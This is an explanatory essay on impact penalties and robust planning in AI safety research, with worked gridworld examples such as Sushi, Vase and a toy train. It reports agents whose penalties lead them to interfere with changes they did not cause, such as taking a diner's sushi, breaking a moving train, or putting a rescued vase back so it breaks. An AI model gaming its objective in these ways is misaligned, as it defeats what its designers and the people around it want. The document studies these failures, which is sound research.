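# Why impact penalties address only the changes an agent causes, not drift in its environment

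## Impact penalties, uncertainty sets and three kinds of change

An impact penalty lowers an artificial agent's reward when the world differs from a baseline, such as the state of the world when the agent was switched on. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to limit side effects, the damage an agent does to things its designers didn't think to mention. Uncertainty sets come from a separate line of work, robust planning. The designer doesn't know exactly how the world responds to the agent's actions, so they write down a set of possibilities and have the agent plan for the worst one. Both devices make an agent more cautious. When the agent is the source of change, it is reasonable to expect that leaving the world mostly alone will keep it close to what the agent learned. That expectation is much less safe when the world also changes on its own.

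### An office robot and its transition law

Suppose a robot carries boxes across an office. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the office at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase on the floor is standing or in pieces. An action is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving, lifting or putting down. One action, the no-op, is to do nothing for that step. The reward is a number the robot receives after each step, such as 10 points for delivering a box.

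The transition law gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Suppose a strip of polished floor lies between the robot and the far door. If the robot steps onto the strip, it gets across with probability 0.95 and slips and breaks the contents of the box with probability 0.05. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got to the strip.

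A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the average total reward it earns, after each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Later rewards therefore count for less. V(π, P) denotes the value of policy π under transition law P. This value depends on the law as well as the policy, so the same route across the office can be a good plan under one law and a bad one under another.

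### Side effects and the penalised reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem of side effects with a box-moving robot of this sort. If the designer rewards only moving the box, and a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything. An agent whose objective covers only part of the environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so it will accept a large disruption there for a tiny gain on its task. The paper also gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average, which is that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and a disturbance tends to move things away from that arrangement.

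One idea is therefore to penalise change in general instead of listing each change to avoid. It is difficult to turn "change to the environment" into a formula, and Amodei and colleagues warned that much could depend on how the designer describes the state. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as one that is constantly changing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the formula manageable by splitting it into two choices that a designer can make separately. At each step the agent receives

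r(s, a) − β · d(s⁺; b)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s⁺ is the state that follows, and b is the baseline state for that same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s⁺ and b into a number, and β sets how much that number weighs against the task.

The formula weighs the penalty against the reward instead of prohibiting impact outright. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with two examples. A robot in a hurry can go around a vase, losing only a little time, so the penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and in that case the reward should be large enough to justify the penalty. A strict rule against irreversible change would forbid making the omelette, however much someone wanted it.

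Three baselines recur in the literature. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. A badly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to resist changes it did not cause or to undo its own useful work.

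Both inaction baselines are hypothetical. No sensor can record the office as it would have been without the robot, so the agent has to compute that state from a model of how the office behaves. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model in their experiments. This is a fair simplification for a study of incentives, but it excludes the problem that matters here, which is that an agent with an outdated model will use that model to compute its baseline too.

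### Three ways to measure a difference

The deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues compare all ask what the agent can still achieve from the current state. Two of them use reachability, R(x; y), which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach y from x, and γ is a discount factor that applies only to reachability. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. When γ is 0.99, R is about 0.90 for a target ten steps away. When γ is 1, distance has no effect, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

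Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Relative reachability looks at every state x in the set of states S and averages the losses:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Attainable utility replaces the reaching of states with a set U of auxiliary goals, each of them a reward function u that need have nothing to do with the task:

d(s; b) = (1/|U|) · Σᵤ |Vᵤ(b) − Vᵤ(s)|

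Vᵤ(s) is the largest discounted total of reward u that the agent could collect from s onwards if it pursued only u. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed this measure, and a penalty that uses it is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

A toy calculation shows how the measures differ. Suppose a room contains two vases, and the robot can break either at any time but repair neither. Ignoring everything else, there are four states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. The baseline is the room with both whole, and γ is 1 for reachability. Once the robot breaks the left vase, it cannot return to the baseline, so the unreachability penalty is 1. Breaking the right vase as well adds nothing to this penalty. Relative reachability does penalize the second break. With the left vase broken, the robot can no longer reach two of the four states,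 which gives a penalty of 0.5. With both broken, it can no longer reach three, which gives 0.75. For attainable utility, take two auxiliary goals, one that gives a point for every step on which the left vase is whole and another that does the same for the right vase. With a discount factor of 0.9, each goal is worth 10 points at the baseline. Breaking one vase then gives an average penalty of 5, and breaking both gives 10.

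The relative reachability formula counts only losses, while the attainable utility formula uses the absolute difference, so it also penalizes an agent for becoming better able to pursue an auxiliary goal. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate design choice, and either measure can take either form.

R and V both contain a maximum over policies, and the result of a policy depends on the transition law. So the deviation measure, like the inaction baselines, depends on the agent's model. For example, a robot that underestimates how often it slips will overestimate what it can still reach.

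### Planning for the worst law in a set

The office robot estimated its slip probability of 0.05 from a limited number of crossings, so the true figure could well be different. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), describe the standard response. The designer collects all the transition laws that are plausible given the data into an uncertainty set, and the agent picks the policy whose value is highest under the worst law in that set. This is like a game in which the agent chooses a policy knowing that an adversary will then choose the law in the set that is worst for that policy.

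Suppose the data are compatible with any slip probability from 0.02 to 0.10. Crossing the polished strip earns 10 points if the robot stays upright and nothing if it slips. A carpeted route round the edge carries no risk of slipping, but the delay reduces its value to 8 points. In the worst case within the set, the robot slips one time in ten and the strip is worth 9 points on average, so the cautious robot takes the strip.

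What does the robot get for its caution? Write P_true for the law that actually governs the office. Then

V(π, P_true) ≥ the minimum of V(π, P) over all P in the set, *if* P_true is in the set.

The guaranteed value is the smallest across all the laws in the uncertainty set, so the true value cannot be lower if the true law is in the set. For example, if the real slip probability is 0.07, the strip is worth 9.3 points, which is above the guaranteed 9. A slip probability of 0.30 lies outside the set, so the guarantee does not cover it.

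The following three uncertainty sets are all built around what the agent encountered in training. Grand-Clément's first example starts from the average of past transitions and includes every transition law whose probabilities lie within some distance ε of that average, with ε adjusted to the number of observations. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) centres its set on the transition law of the training environment and includes every law within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of it (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another). *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) lets an adversary shift the next state predicted by a learned model within a fixed radius. Such a set represents how badly the designer may have misjudged the world as it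 was. It does not forecast how the world will change, so it covers later change only to the extent that its margin happens to be wide enough.

The margin should not be made as large as possible because, as Kim and Sreenath point out, an agent that plans against every possible model becomes far too pessimistic. Herremans and colleagues saw a similar effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose torso they made heavier or lighter than in training. A larger radius made the robot more robust up to a point and helped over a range of settings, but increasing it further made performance worse. If the set is defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, no finite radius can cover events that the central law rules out, because the divergence becomes infinite as soon as a law gives such an event any chance. For example, if the central law gives a fall on the carpet probability zero, so does every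 law in the set. Herremans and colleagues instead use optimal transport cost, which does not have this restriction.

The guarantee also rests on an unstated assumption that the adversary chooses one law and keeps it. Grand-Clément gives a small example, restated here in terms of doors, of what can go wrong when the law changes, even within the set. An agent repeatedly goes through one of two doors and then returns to the start. One door leads to a reward of 1, the other to nothing, and the uncertainty set has exactly two members, "left is good" and "right is good". If the law never changes, the agent can toss a coin on the first trip, learn which door is good, and use that door from then on. With γ = 0.9 this plan earns about 4.29 whichever law holds, while tossing a coin on every trip earns about 2.37. If the good door instead switches after the first trip and stays switched, both laws are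 still in the set, but the agent that learned from its first trip keeps using the worthless door and earns only 0.45, while the agent that tosses a coin on every trip still earns 2.37.

Grand-Clément also shows when this problem disappears. A set is rectangular in the strictest sense (sa-rectangular, for state and action) if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. If such a set is closed, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and its worst-case value is the same whether the adversary keeps one law or picks a new one from the set at every step. An agent that has planned in this way can therefore tolerate a changing law as long as the law stays within the set, but this guarantee does not cover laws outside it.

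### Three kinds of change

Much confusion about impact penalties comes from using "change" for three largely unrelated things, which need separate names.

Some changes the agent causes. The robot walks into the vase, and the vase breaks. Without the robot it would still be standing.

Exogenous change is change of state that the agent did not cause, and it may follow a law that the agent fully knows. For example, a conveyor belt in the office might carry parcels one square to the right at every step. The state keeps changing, but the office is no less predictable, because a robot that has learned how the belt works can predict where a parcel will be in ten steps.

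Drift is a change in the transition law that the agent did not cause. For example, the polish on the floor wears unevenly over a winter, and the probability of slipping on the strip rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The robot may take the same step from the same state as before, but it is now more likely to slip. If the robot had spilled water on the strip, the slippery floor would count among the changes it caused, and an impact penalty could at least in principle apply.

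Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between exogenous change and drift in different terms. They divide one step of interaction into five parts: how the starting state arises, how the agent observes the state, how hardware and software carry out its policy, how the state changes, and how the reward arises. A shift occurs only when the mechanism behind at least one part changes. They give the example of a grid with moving obstacles. If the obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, no shift occurs, even though the grid keeps changing. If somebody replaces the rule with random moves or two-cell moves, the transition dynamics have shifted. Drift, as used here, means a shift in the transition dynamics that the agent did not cause.

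Wibowo and colleagues also separate shifts by their timing. The law may change between training and deployment, while the agent is already at work, or both. A test world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is an example of the first. An agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower than it was in training. The agent has done nothing to move it. The designers deliberately did not train the agent on many versions of the lake, because a bridge in a new place would then have been familiar. In the worn floor example, the odds change while the robot is already at work.

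Whether a change counts as exogenous change or drift depends on how the agent's state is described and what law the agent has learned. If the designer adds the thickness of the polish to the state, and the robot learns how polish wears and how slipping depends on it, then the same winter brings exogenous change under a known law, and no drift. In principle, a rich enough description could turn all drift into exogenous change. In practice, every agent works with a particular description and a law learned from data that stop at some date, and its uncertainty set consists of laws over that description. Once these are fixed, the distinction is sharp, and it determines whether the robust guarantee still applies. A worn floor can put the true law outside the set, while a moving conveyor belt does not.

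### The hope that low impact keeps the model valid

There is an attractive argument for combining an impact penalty with an uncertainty set. An agent's model is most trustworthy near the situations it learned from. If the agent rearranges its surroundings on a large scale, it will eventually produce situations that nobody has seen, where its model may be wrong in ways the uncertainty set does not cover. An impact penalty discourages large rearrangements, so it should keep the agent in familiar situations, where the true law lies in the set and the worst-case guarantee holds.

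This is a natural inference, but people proposed impact penalties for a more modest reason. The Alignment Forum's page on *low impact* expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of everything it must not disturb would be long and full of value judgements. Amodei and colleagues classed side effects and distributional shift as different kinds of problem from the start. Side effects come from a wrong objective, which does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Distributional shift belongs with the cases in which the objective is right but the agent's beliefs are wrong. Under this division, an impact penalty repairs the objective and would correct the beliefs only by luck.

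The a closest methods in the technical literature to the hope are those that directly keep an agent near its data. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) notes that an agent optimising against a fixed model may reach states the model gets wrong. It therefore trains several models on the same prediction task and subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the largest squared difference between any two models' predictions. The penalty is small where the models have seen plenty of data, because their predictions agree there. Herremans and colleagues also use disagreement, but to shorten planning. The agent stops simulating further ahead once the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, their method made the arm more robust than the original policy did when it included this precaution, but did worse than the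 original policy without it.

So there is good evidence that an agent does better when it stays where its model is reliable. But these methods measure reliability, or something close to it, while an impact penalty measures distance from a baseline. The two measures can disagree in either direction. A robot trained in hundreds of wrecked offices might predict the course of a wreck very well and still incur a heavy penalty for causing one. A robot that touches nothing in an office where the floor has worn incurs no penalty for the wear under either inaction baseline, since the floor would have worn without it. Its prediction of what happens on the polished strip is still wrong.

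Checking whether models disagree would not necessarily reveal the problem either. Models that all learned from crossings made before the winter can agree closely on a slip probability of 0.05, because they share the same outdated data. Being familiar with a state means knowing the current law only if the law has not changed, and anyone who infers from low impact that a model is valid is assuming that it has not.

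## Sushi on a conveyor belt: comparing the world with its starting state

The starting-state baseline is easy to compute because the agent needs only a record of the starting state, not a model of what would have happened otherwise. It works well if the agent is the only source of change, because the agent must then have caused any difference from the record. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world called Sushi to see what happens when something besides the agent moves.

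### Two equally long routes to the goal

Sushi is a gridworld, a room divided into squares, that represents a conveyor belt restaurant. After every action the agent takes, the belt moves one square to the right, carrying a single dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode (one run of the simulation), and loses no points for taking steps. It can reach the goal by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or by stepping into the dish's square, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

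The belt follows one fixed rule, so this example has exogenous change but no drift. The task reward is the same whether or not the diner gets to eat, so if an agent with a penalty takes the dish every time, the penalty is the cause.

The goal square was added in April 2019, according to the change log of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite. In the original version the agent had nothing to earn, which caused convergence problems in training, according to DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*.

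### Why the agent pays for the diner's meal

A simplified version of the restaurant ignores the agent's position and tracks only the dish, which has five possible states: on the first, second or third square of the belt, off the belt, or eaten. The belt carries the dish one square per step, and the diner eats it after the third square. The agent can reach only the second and third squares, where it can lift the dish off or put it back. With a reachability discount of 1, the penalties under the starting-state baseline are as follows.

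| After step | Agent leaves the dish | Relative reachability | Agent removes the dish | Relative reachability | Unreachability, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second square | 0.2 | second square | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | third square | 0.2 | off the belt | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | eaten | 0.8 | off the belt | 0.2 | 1 |

At the start, the agent can reach all five states. After one step the dish has left the first square for good, so the agent can reach only four. If the diner then eats the dish, the agent loses access to three more, because nobody can put an eaten dish back on the belt. An agent that removes the dish in time keeps those three states within reach and receives a penalty of 0.2 per step instead of 0.8. Attainable utility gives a similar result, since any auxiliary goal that needs a whole dish can't be achieved once the dish is eaten.

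The penalty formula compares the current state with the starting state, without accounting for who caused the change. The diner's meal therefore adds as much to the penalty as if the agent had thrown the sushi away. The penalty for the meal disappears under either inaction baseline, because the diner would also have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing.

### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each state and updates it with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and always took the action with the highest estimate during the last 1,000. They ran every experiment with 20 random seeds. They scored the agents with a performance function that was hidden from them, and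 rescaled the scores so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for taking the sushi off the belt.

The agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no reason to prefer either route and happened to avoid the dish most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. With the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, every deviation measure scored close to 1. Neither discounting nor the choice between penalizing only losses and penalizing all differences made much difference.

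The score of 0 is stronger evidence because the researchers had tuned the penalty weight β in the agents' favour. For each penalty they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance here is a hidden score that a real designer would not have. Even so, no value of β kept the agent away from the dish. In this layout the agent loses no reward by removing the dish, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make it do so, and a β below 0.1 should not have helped.

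A second group found the same behaviour with a different kind of agent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used a gridworld in which a pallet moves left towards a human, and the agent can block the pallet by touching it. The agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal, planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and were given an attainable utility penalty based on 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The version with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, even though its auxiliary goals were random and nobody had told it that pallets matter.

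Turner and colleagues say the problem arises because comparing the world with its starting state assumes that people have put that state in order and want it to stay that way. In a restaurant, people have arranged a process instead. A dish is on the belt to be eaten, so an agent that preserves it defeats the belt's purpose.

### When a charge changes behaviour

The unreachability measure is an exception. Combined with the starting-state baseline, it produced no interference in Sushi. Once the belt moves after the agent's first action, the starting state is out of reach, and the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent does (last column of the table). The diner's meal cannot increase the penalty, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the meal.

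The general rule is simple. If a change costs the agent the same amount under every available policy, the charge is a constant, and subtracting a constant from every option leaves the best option where it was. If the agent can avoid the charge by preventing the change, the charge is an incentive to interfere. The agent does better by interfering when

β × (the penalty it avoids) > (the task reward it gives up)

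In the simplified restaurant, removing the dish reduces the penalty by 0.6β per step once the diner would have eaten. Suppose the episode has ten such steps and the agent loses 3 points of task reward by removing the dish. Without discounting, the agent will interfere if 6β is greater than 3, so β must be greater than 0.5. In Sushi, the agent loses no task reward by interfering, so any positive β is enough.

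Whether the penalty is constant therefore depends on what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues mention that a starting-state baseline penalizes the movement of a clock's hands. A robot that cannot reach the clock incurs this penalty and carries on with its work. If its owner fits a longer arm, the same penalty gives it a reason to stop the clock. An agent that interferes with nothing in testing may start to interfere once it becomes more capable, even if nobody changes its reward.

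A constant penalty can also cause problems. DeepMind Safety Research points out that a fixed penalty at every step works like a movement penalty, and adds that unreachability avoids interference in Sushi "arguably, for the wrong reason". The agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode sooner. This makes no difference in Sushi because the two routes are equally long, but if the careful route were longer, the penalty would push the agent towards the careless one.

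The more serious problem, as the two vases illustrated, is that further damage adds nothing to the unreachability penalty once it is at its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in a gridworld called Box, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and cannot restore the starting state afterwards. Under the unreachability penalty, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck, although a slightly longer path would have left it movable. The formula also gives 1 in Sushi, although there the belt rather than the agent makes the starting state unreachable.

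### A formal definition of interference

So far "interference" has meant acting to stop a change for the sake of the penalty and not of the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a definition. It starts from a baseline policy π′, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. Next, the task reward is set to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward r_aux, the part of its reward meant to discourage side effects. The value of a policy π in this taskless world is

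W(π) = the expected value of r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state and the later states are those the agent passes through when it follows π. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int satisfies

W(π_int) > W(π′)

An agent with no task has no legitimate reason to depart from the default. If it can still earn more reward by departing, the auxiliary reward must be the cause. The definition also covers penalties, since a penalty is a negative auxiliary reward.

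The 2020 paper applies this test to an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out future tasks. Each possible task i consists of reaching one goal state and has a probability F(i). Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that goal state from s, with γ as the discount factor. At every step before the last, the agent receives

r_aux(s) = β · (1 − γ) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

If all tasks are equally likely, this is proportional to the average reachability of all states. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline subtracts that reachability from its value at the start. Because the starting value never changes, the two create much the same incentives. The main difference is that relative reachability ignores gains.

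The smallest example has two states, x₀ (a dish on a plate) and x₁ (an empty plate). The agent starts in x₀, where action a lets the diner eat, leading to x₁, and action b holds the dish back, leaving the agent in x₀. The agent cannot return from x₁ to x₀. The baseline policy always takes a.

From x₀ the agent can carry out the task "be in x₀" at once and the task "be in x₁" after one step, so V₀(x₀) = 1 and V₁(x₀) = γ. From x₁ it can carry out only the second, so V₀(x₁) = 0 and V₁(x₁) = 1. Adding up the auxiliary rewards over time gives

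W(always a) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ · F(1)

W(always b) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ · (F(0) + γF(1))

Always taking b is therefore better whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). Staying in x₀ keeps both tasks available and only delays the second by one step. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is a hundredth of F(1), so an agent that values keeping its options open has an interference incentive to hold the dish back unless the task "be in x₁" is at least 100 times as likely as the task "be in x₀".

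### Paying for a detour

For the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues changed the Sushi layout to make the route that interferes with the dish longer than the direct one, so the agent with no auxiliary reward went straight to the goal and never touched the sushi. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state did the same, because that reward was zero whatever it did.

The agent with the future-task reward took the detour and interfered once per episode on average. It stopped when the researchers added a baseline policy of doing nothing, which limits the reward to tasks that would still have been achievable by default. In deterministic worlds, this provably removes the incentive to interfere. These results are from the last 1,000 of 50,000 episodes, over 10 random seeds, with reachability computed exactly. The researchers also tested a version that estimates reachability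 with a small neural network, which would be easier to scale up. Over 50 seeds, it interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline policy and 0.05 times with it.

The two sets of Sushi experiments complement each other because the researchers tuned β differently. In the earlier set, they chose the value that gave the best behaviour, and the agent still interfered, but interfering took no extra steps. In the later set, interfering took extra steps, but they chose the largest β that still let the agent collect its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. The later result therefore shows that a heavily weighted auxiliary reward can make the agent take a detour to interfere, though a lightly weighted one might well not have done so.

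### Other methods that look back to the start

Researchers have largely given up the starting-state baseline for impact penalties. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reported in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that recent work mainly used the two inaction baselines. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility preservation, compares each action with a baseline action. But methods designed for other purposes also use the starting state as the reference point.

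One such purpose is to spare people the work of tidying up after a robot that learns by trial and error. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return everything to a state typical of the start. Before the forward policy takes an action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent blocks the action and switches to the reset policy. A person has to step in only after several failed resets. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training while needing half as many manual resets.

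These tasks contain no belt and no diner, so they don't test for interference. Krakovna and colleagues expect methods of this kind to interfere. If the reset policy can put a dish back in its starting place, it earns reward for taking the diner's food. If a successful reset requires the dish to be back where it started and the belt has made that impossible, every action has a recovery estimate of zero. The reset policy then vetoes all of them, and the robot stops working until a person comes to help. This happens because the veto compares each estimate with a fixed threshold, whereas subtracting the same penalty from every action's reward would leave their ranking unchanged.

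*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses the starting state as evidence of what people want. If people have been walking around a room for a long time and the vase in it is still whole, they probably care about the vase. The algorithm assumes that a person called Alice acted in the environment before the robot arrived. It considers the paths by which she could have reached the starting state s₀ and looks for the reward weights θ that maximize p(s₀ | θ), the probability of that state given those weights. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward for its own task.

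Because this method compares the world with its starting state, Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere in a changing environment. Shah and colleagues observed such interference when they put a toy train on a track in the room. They gave the state one feature for each possible position of the train and another for whether it was broken. A robot penalised for any deviation from the starting features immediately broke the train so that it would stay where it was. Breaking it probably incurred a smaller penalty, because a train that has moved differs from the start in two features, the position it left and the position it now occupies, while a train broken at its starting position differs in only one.

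The robot with the inferred reward left the train alone. The algorithm put no weight on the train's position, because a preference for one position would not have helped to explain s₀. This inference required the transition law. Shah and colleagues note that without that law, it is hard to tell whether people brought about a feature of the starting state or whether it would have been there anyway.

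In another of their tests, the train stops after ten steps unless someone replaces its battery. The robot's task reward covers only reaching a door. At the start, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running, so the algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot brings it the remaining battery. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, the 2020 definition counts this as an interference incentive, because the robot departs from the baseline for a reason other than its task. But Alice wants the train to keep running, whereas the diner in Sushi wants the dish to disappear. The definition identifies when an agent has a reason to stop a change it did not cause, but not whether anyone wants that change stopped.

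## A vase about to fall: comparing the world with one where the agent never acted

The inaction baseline compares the present with what it would be without the agent, rather than with the past. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They wanted to give a very powerful AI a simple goal, such as making paperclips, without it seizing the Earth's resources to make more of them.

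### A world in which the AI stayed off

Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the goal, R is the impact penalty and μ sets its weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an even more enormous gain on its task.

To define R, they need a world without the AI, and they get it from a single event. The signal that turns on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. They then describe each possible world by the values V of millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of the penalties they consider is

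R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

This is the largest difference the AI's being on makes to the probability of any combination of values.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a storm over Dhaka next week, and the AI can't affect it. The probability is 0.3 whether the AI is on or off, so the storm adds nothing to the penalty R, and the AI would gain nothing by trying to prevent it.

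The same subtraction can penalize an AI for preventing a disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and an AI that could aim a laser to deflect it. For simplicity, let V record only whether the asteroid hits, and let u be 1 if it is deflected and 0 otherwise. Without the AI the asteroid hits for certain, so deflecting it gives R = 1 and U = 1 − μ, while letting it hit gives U = 0. If μ is greater than 1, the AI lets it hit. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the job between two AIs, each of which works out one coordinate for the laser and cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so each AI can supply its coordinate and still count as low-impact.

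Later work mostly replaces the blocked signal with an agent that takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues note that the two definitions differ slightly, because an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. For example, people may walk around a robot humming in a corridor even if it never moves. Turning the robot on causes their detour, but the no-op version leaves it out because it also happens when the robot is on and idle. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is active.

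### Why change from outside cancels

With the no-op version, the actual world and the baseline world start in the same state, follow the same transition law, and differ only in the agent's actions. Suppose for now that nothing happens by chance, and let z stand for everything the agent can't influence, such as the wear on a floor it never touches.

At the first step, the law turns z₀ into z₁ in both worlds, whatever the agent does. The same holds at every later step, so z is always the same in both. If wear on the floor has made some state x unreachable, it has done so in both worlds, and the term R(b; x) − R(s; x) in the relative reachability penalty is 0 − 0. Under the starting-state baseline, the term would be 1 − 0, because x was still reachable when the agent started.

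Changes that the agent could prevent but doesn't, such as the diner's meal in Sushi, also cancel out. But if the agent does prevent such a change, the two worlds will differ, and they may continue to differ for as long as the agent runs.

### Rescuing a vase that breaks by default

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Vase to show what can result. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent receives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone. This time, people want the agent to prevent a change that it isn't causing.

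The layout in MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, a later version of the same room, makes it possible to count the steps. The vase starts on the first of four belt squares, moves one square per step and breaks on the square after the fourth. If the agent does nothing, the vase therefore breaks at step 4. The agent can move next to the belt at step 1, push the vase off at step 2 and collect its 50 points. If it wants to put the vase back, it needs four steps to walk round to the other side and one to push. The belt then carries the vase to its end, and it breaks at step 9. (MASA's version has four moves and no no-op, so a designer who wanted an inaction baseline there would have to add one, or have the agent push against a wall.)

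We now treat the vase as either whole or broken, ignore the agent's position, and use undiscounted relative reachability in the form that counts all differences. Both conditions are reachable from a whole vase, but only "broken" is reachable from a broken one. So at each step where the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, the worlds differ in the reachability of one condition out of two, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.5β.

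Without discounting, an agent that saves the vase and keeps it safe incurs this penalty from step 4 to step 20, for a total of 8.5β over 17 steps. An agent that puts the vase back incurs it only from step 4 to step 8, for a total of 2.5β.

| Weight β | Save the vase and keep it | Save it and put it back | Never touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −35 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | −205 | −25 | 0 |

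No positive weight β makes the desired behaviour, keeping the vase, the best choice. Below β = 20, the agent does best by collecting its points and then letting the vase break, and above 20 it does best by never saving the vase. Once β exceeds about 5.9, keeping the vase is worse than never touching it. A longer episode increases the penalty for keeping the vase. With MASA's default limit of 50 steps, that penalty is 23.5β, while the penalty for putting the vase back is still 2.5β.

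Putting the vase back is an example of offsetting. The agent rescues the vase once, but the penalty applies again at every later step because the rescue never happens in the baseline world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives this as a reason for choosing the stepwise inaction baseline, which avoids penalizing the effects of one action several times.

### Which penalties put the vase back

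Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in Vase as they had in Sushi, again keeping the best of eight weights for each penalty. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is the desired behaviour. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure.

| Deviation measure | Discounted reachability or utility | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | puts the vase back | keeps it safe |
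| Relative reachability, losses only | puts the vase back | keeps it safe |
| Relative reachability, all differences | puts the vase back | puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | sometimes keeps it safe | not tested |
| Attainable utility, all differences | puts the vase back | not tested |

Discounting matters because it makes a state less reachable the more steps away it is. Just after the agent pushes the vase off the belt, the state with a broken vase is seven steps away. Without discounting, the agent can certainly reach that state, so its unreachability is 0 and there is nothing to offset. With a discount factor of 0.99, its reachability is 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, and the penalty is about 0.07β per step. This penalty is small, but the agent can remove it without giving up any reward.

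Relative reachability works similarly when it counts only losses. An agent with a whole vase can do everything that an agent with a broken one can, and more, so it has lost nothing if there is no discounting. If the measure counts all differences, the extra options count as a deviation. The mixed result for attainable utility surprised the researchers, who attributed it to convergence problems in training. It is therefore weak evidence that this measure avoids offsetting.

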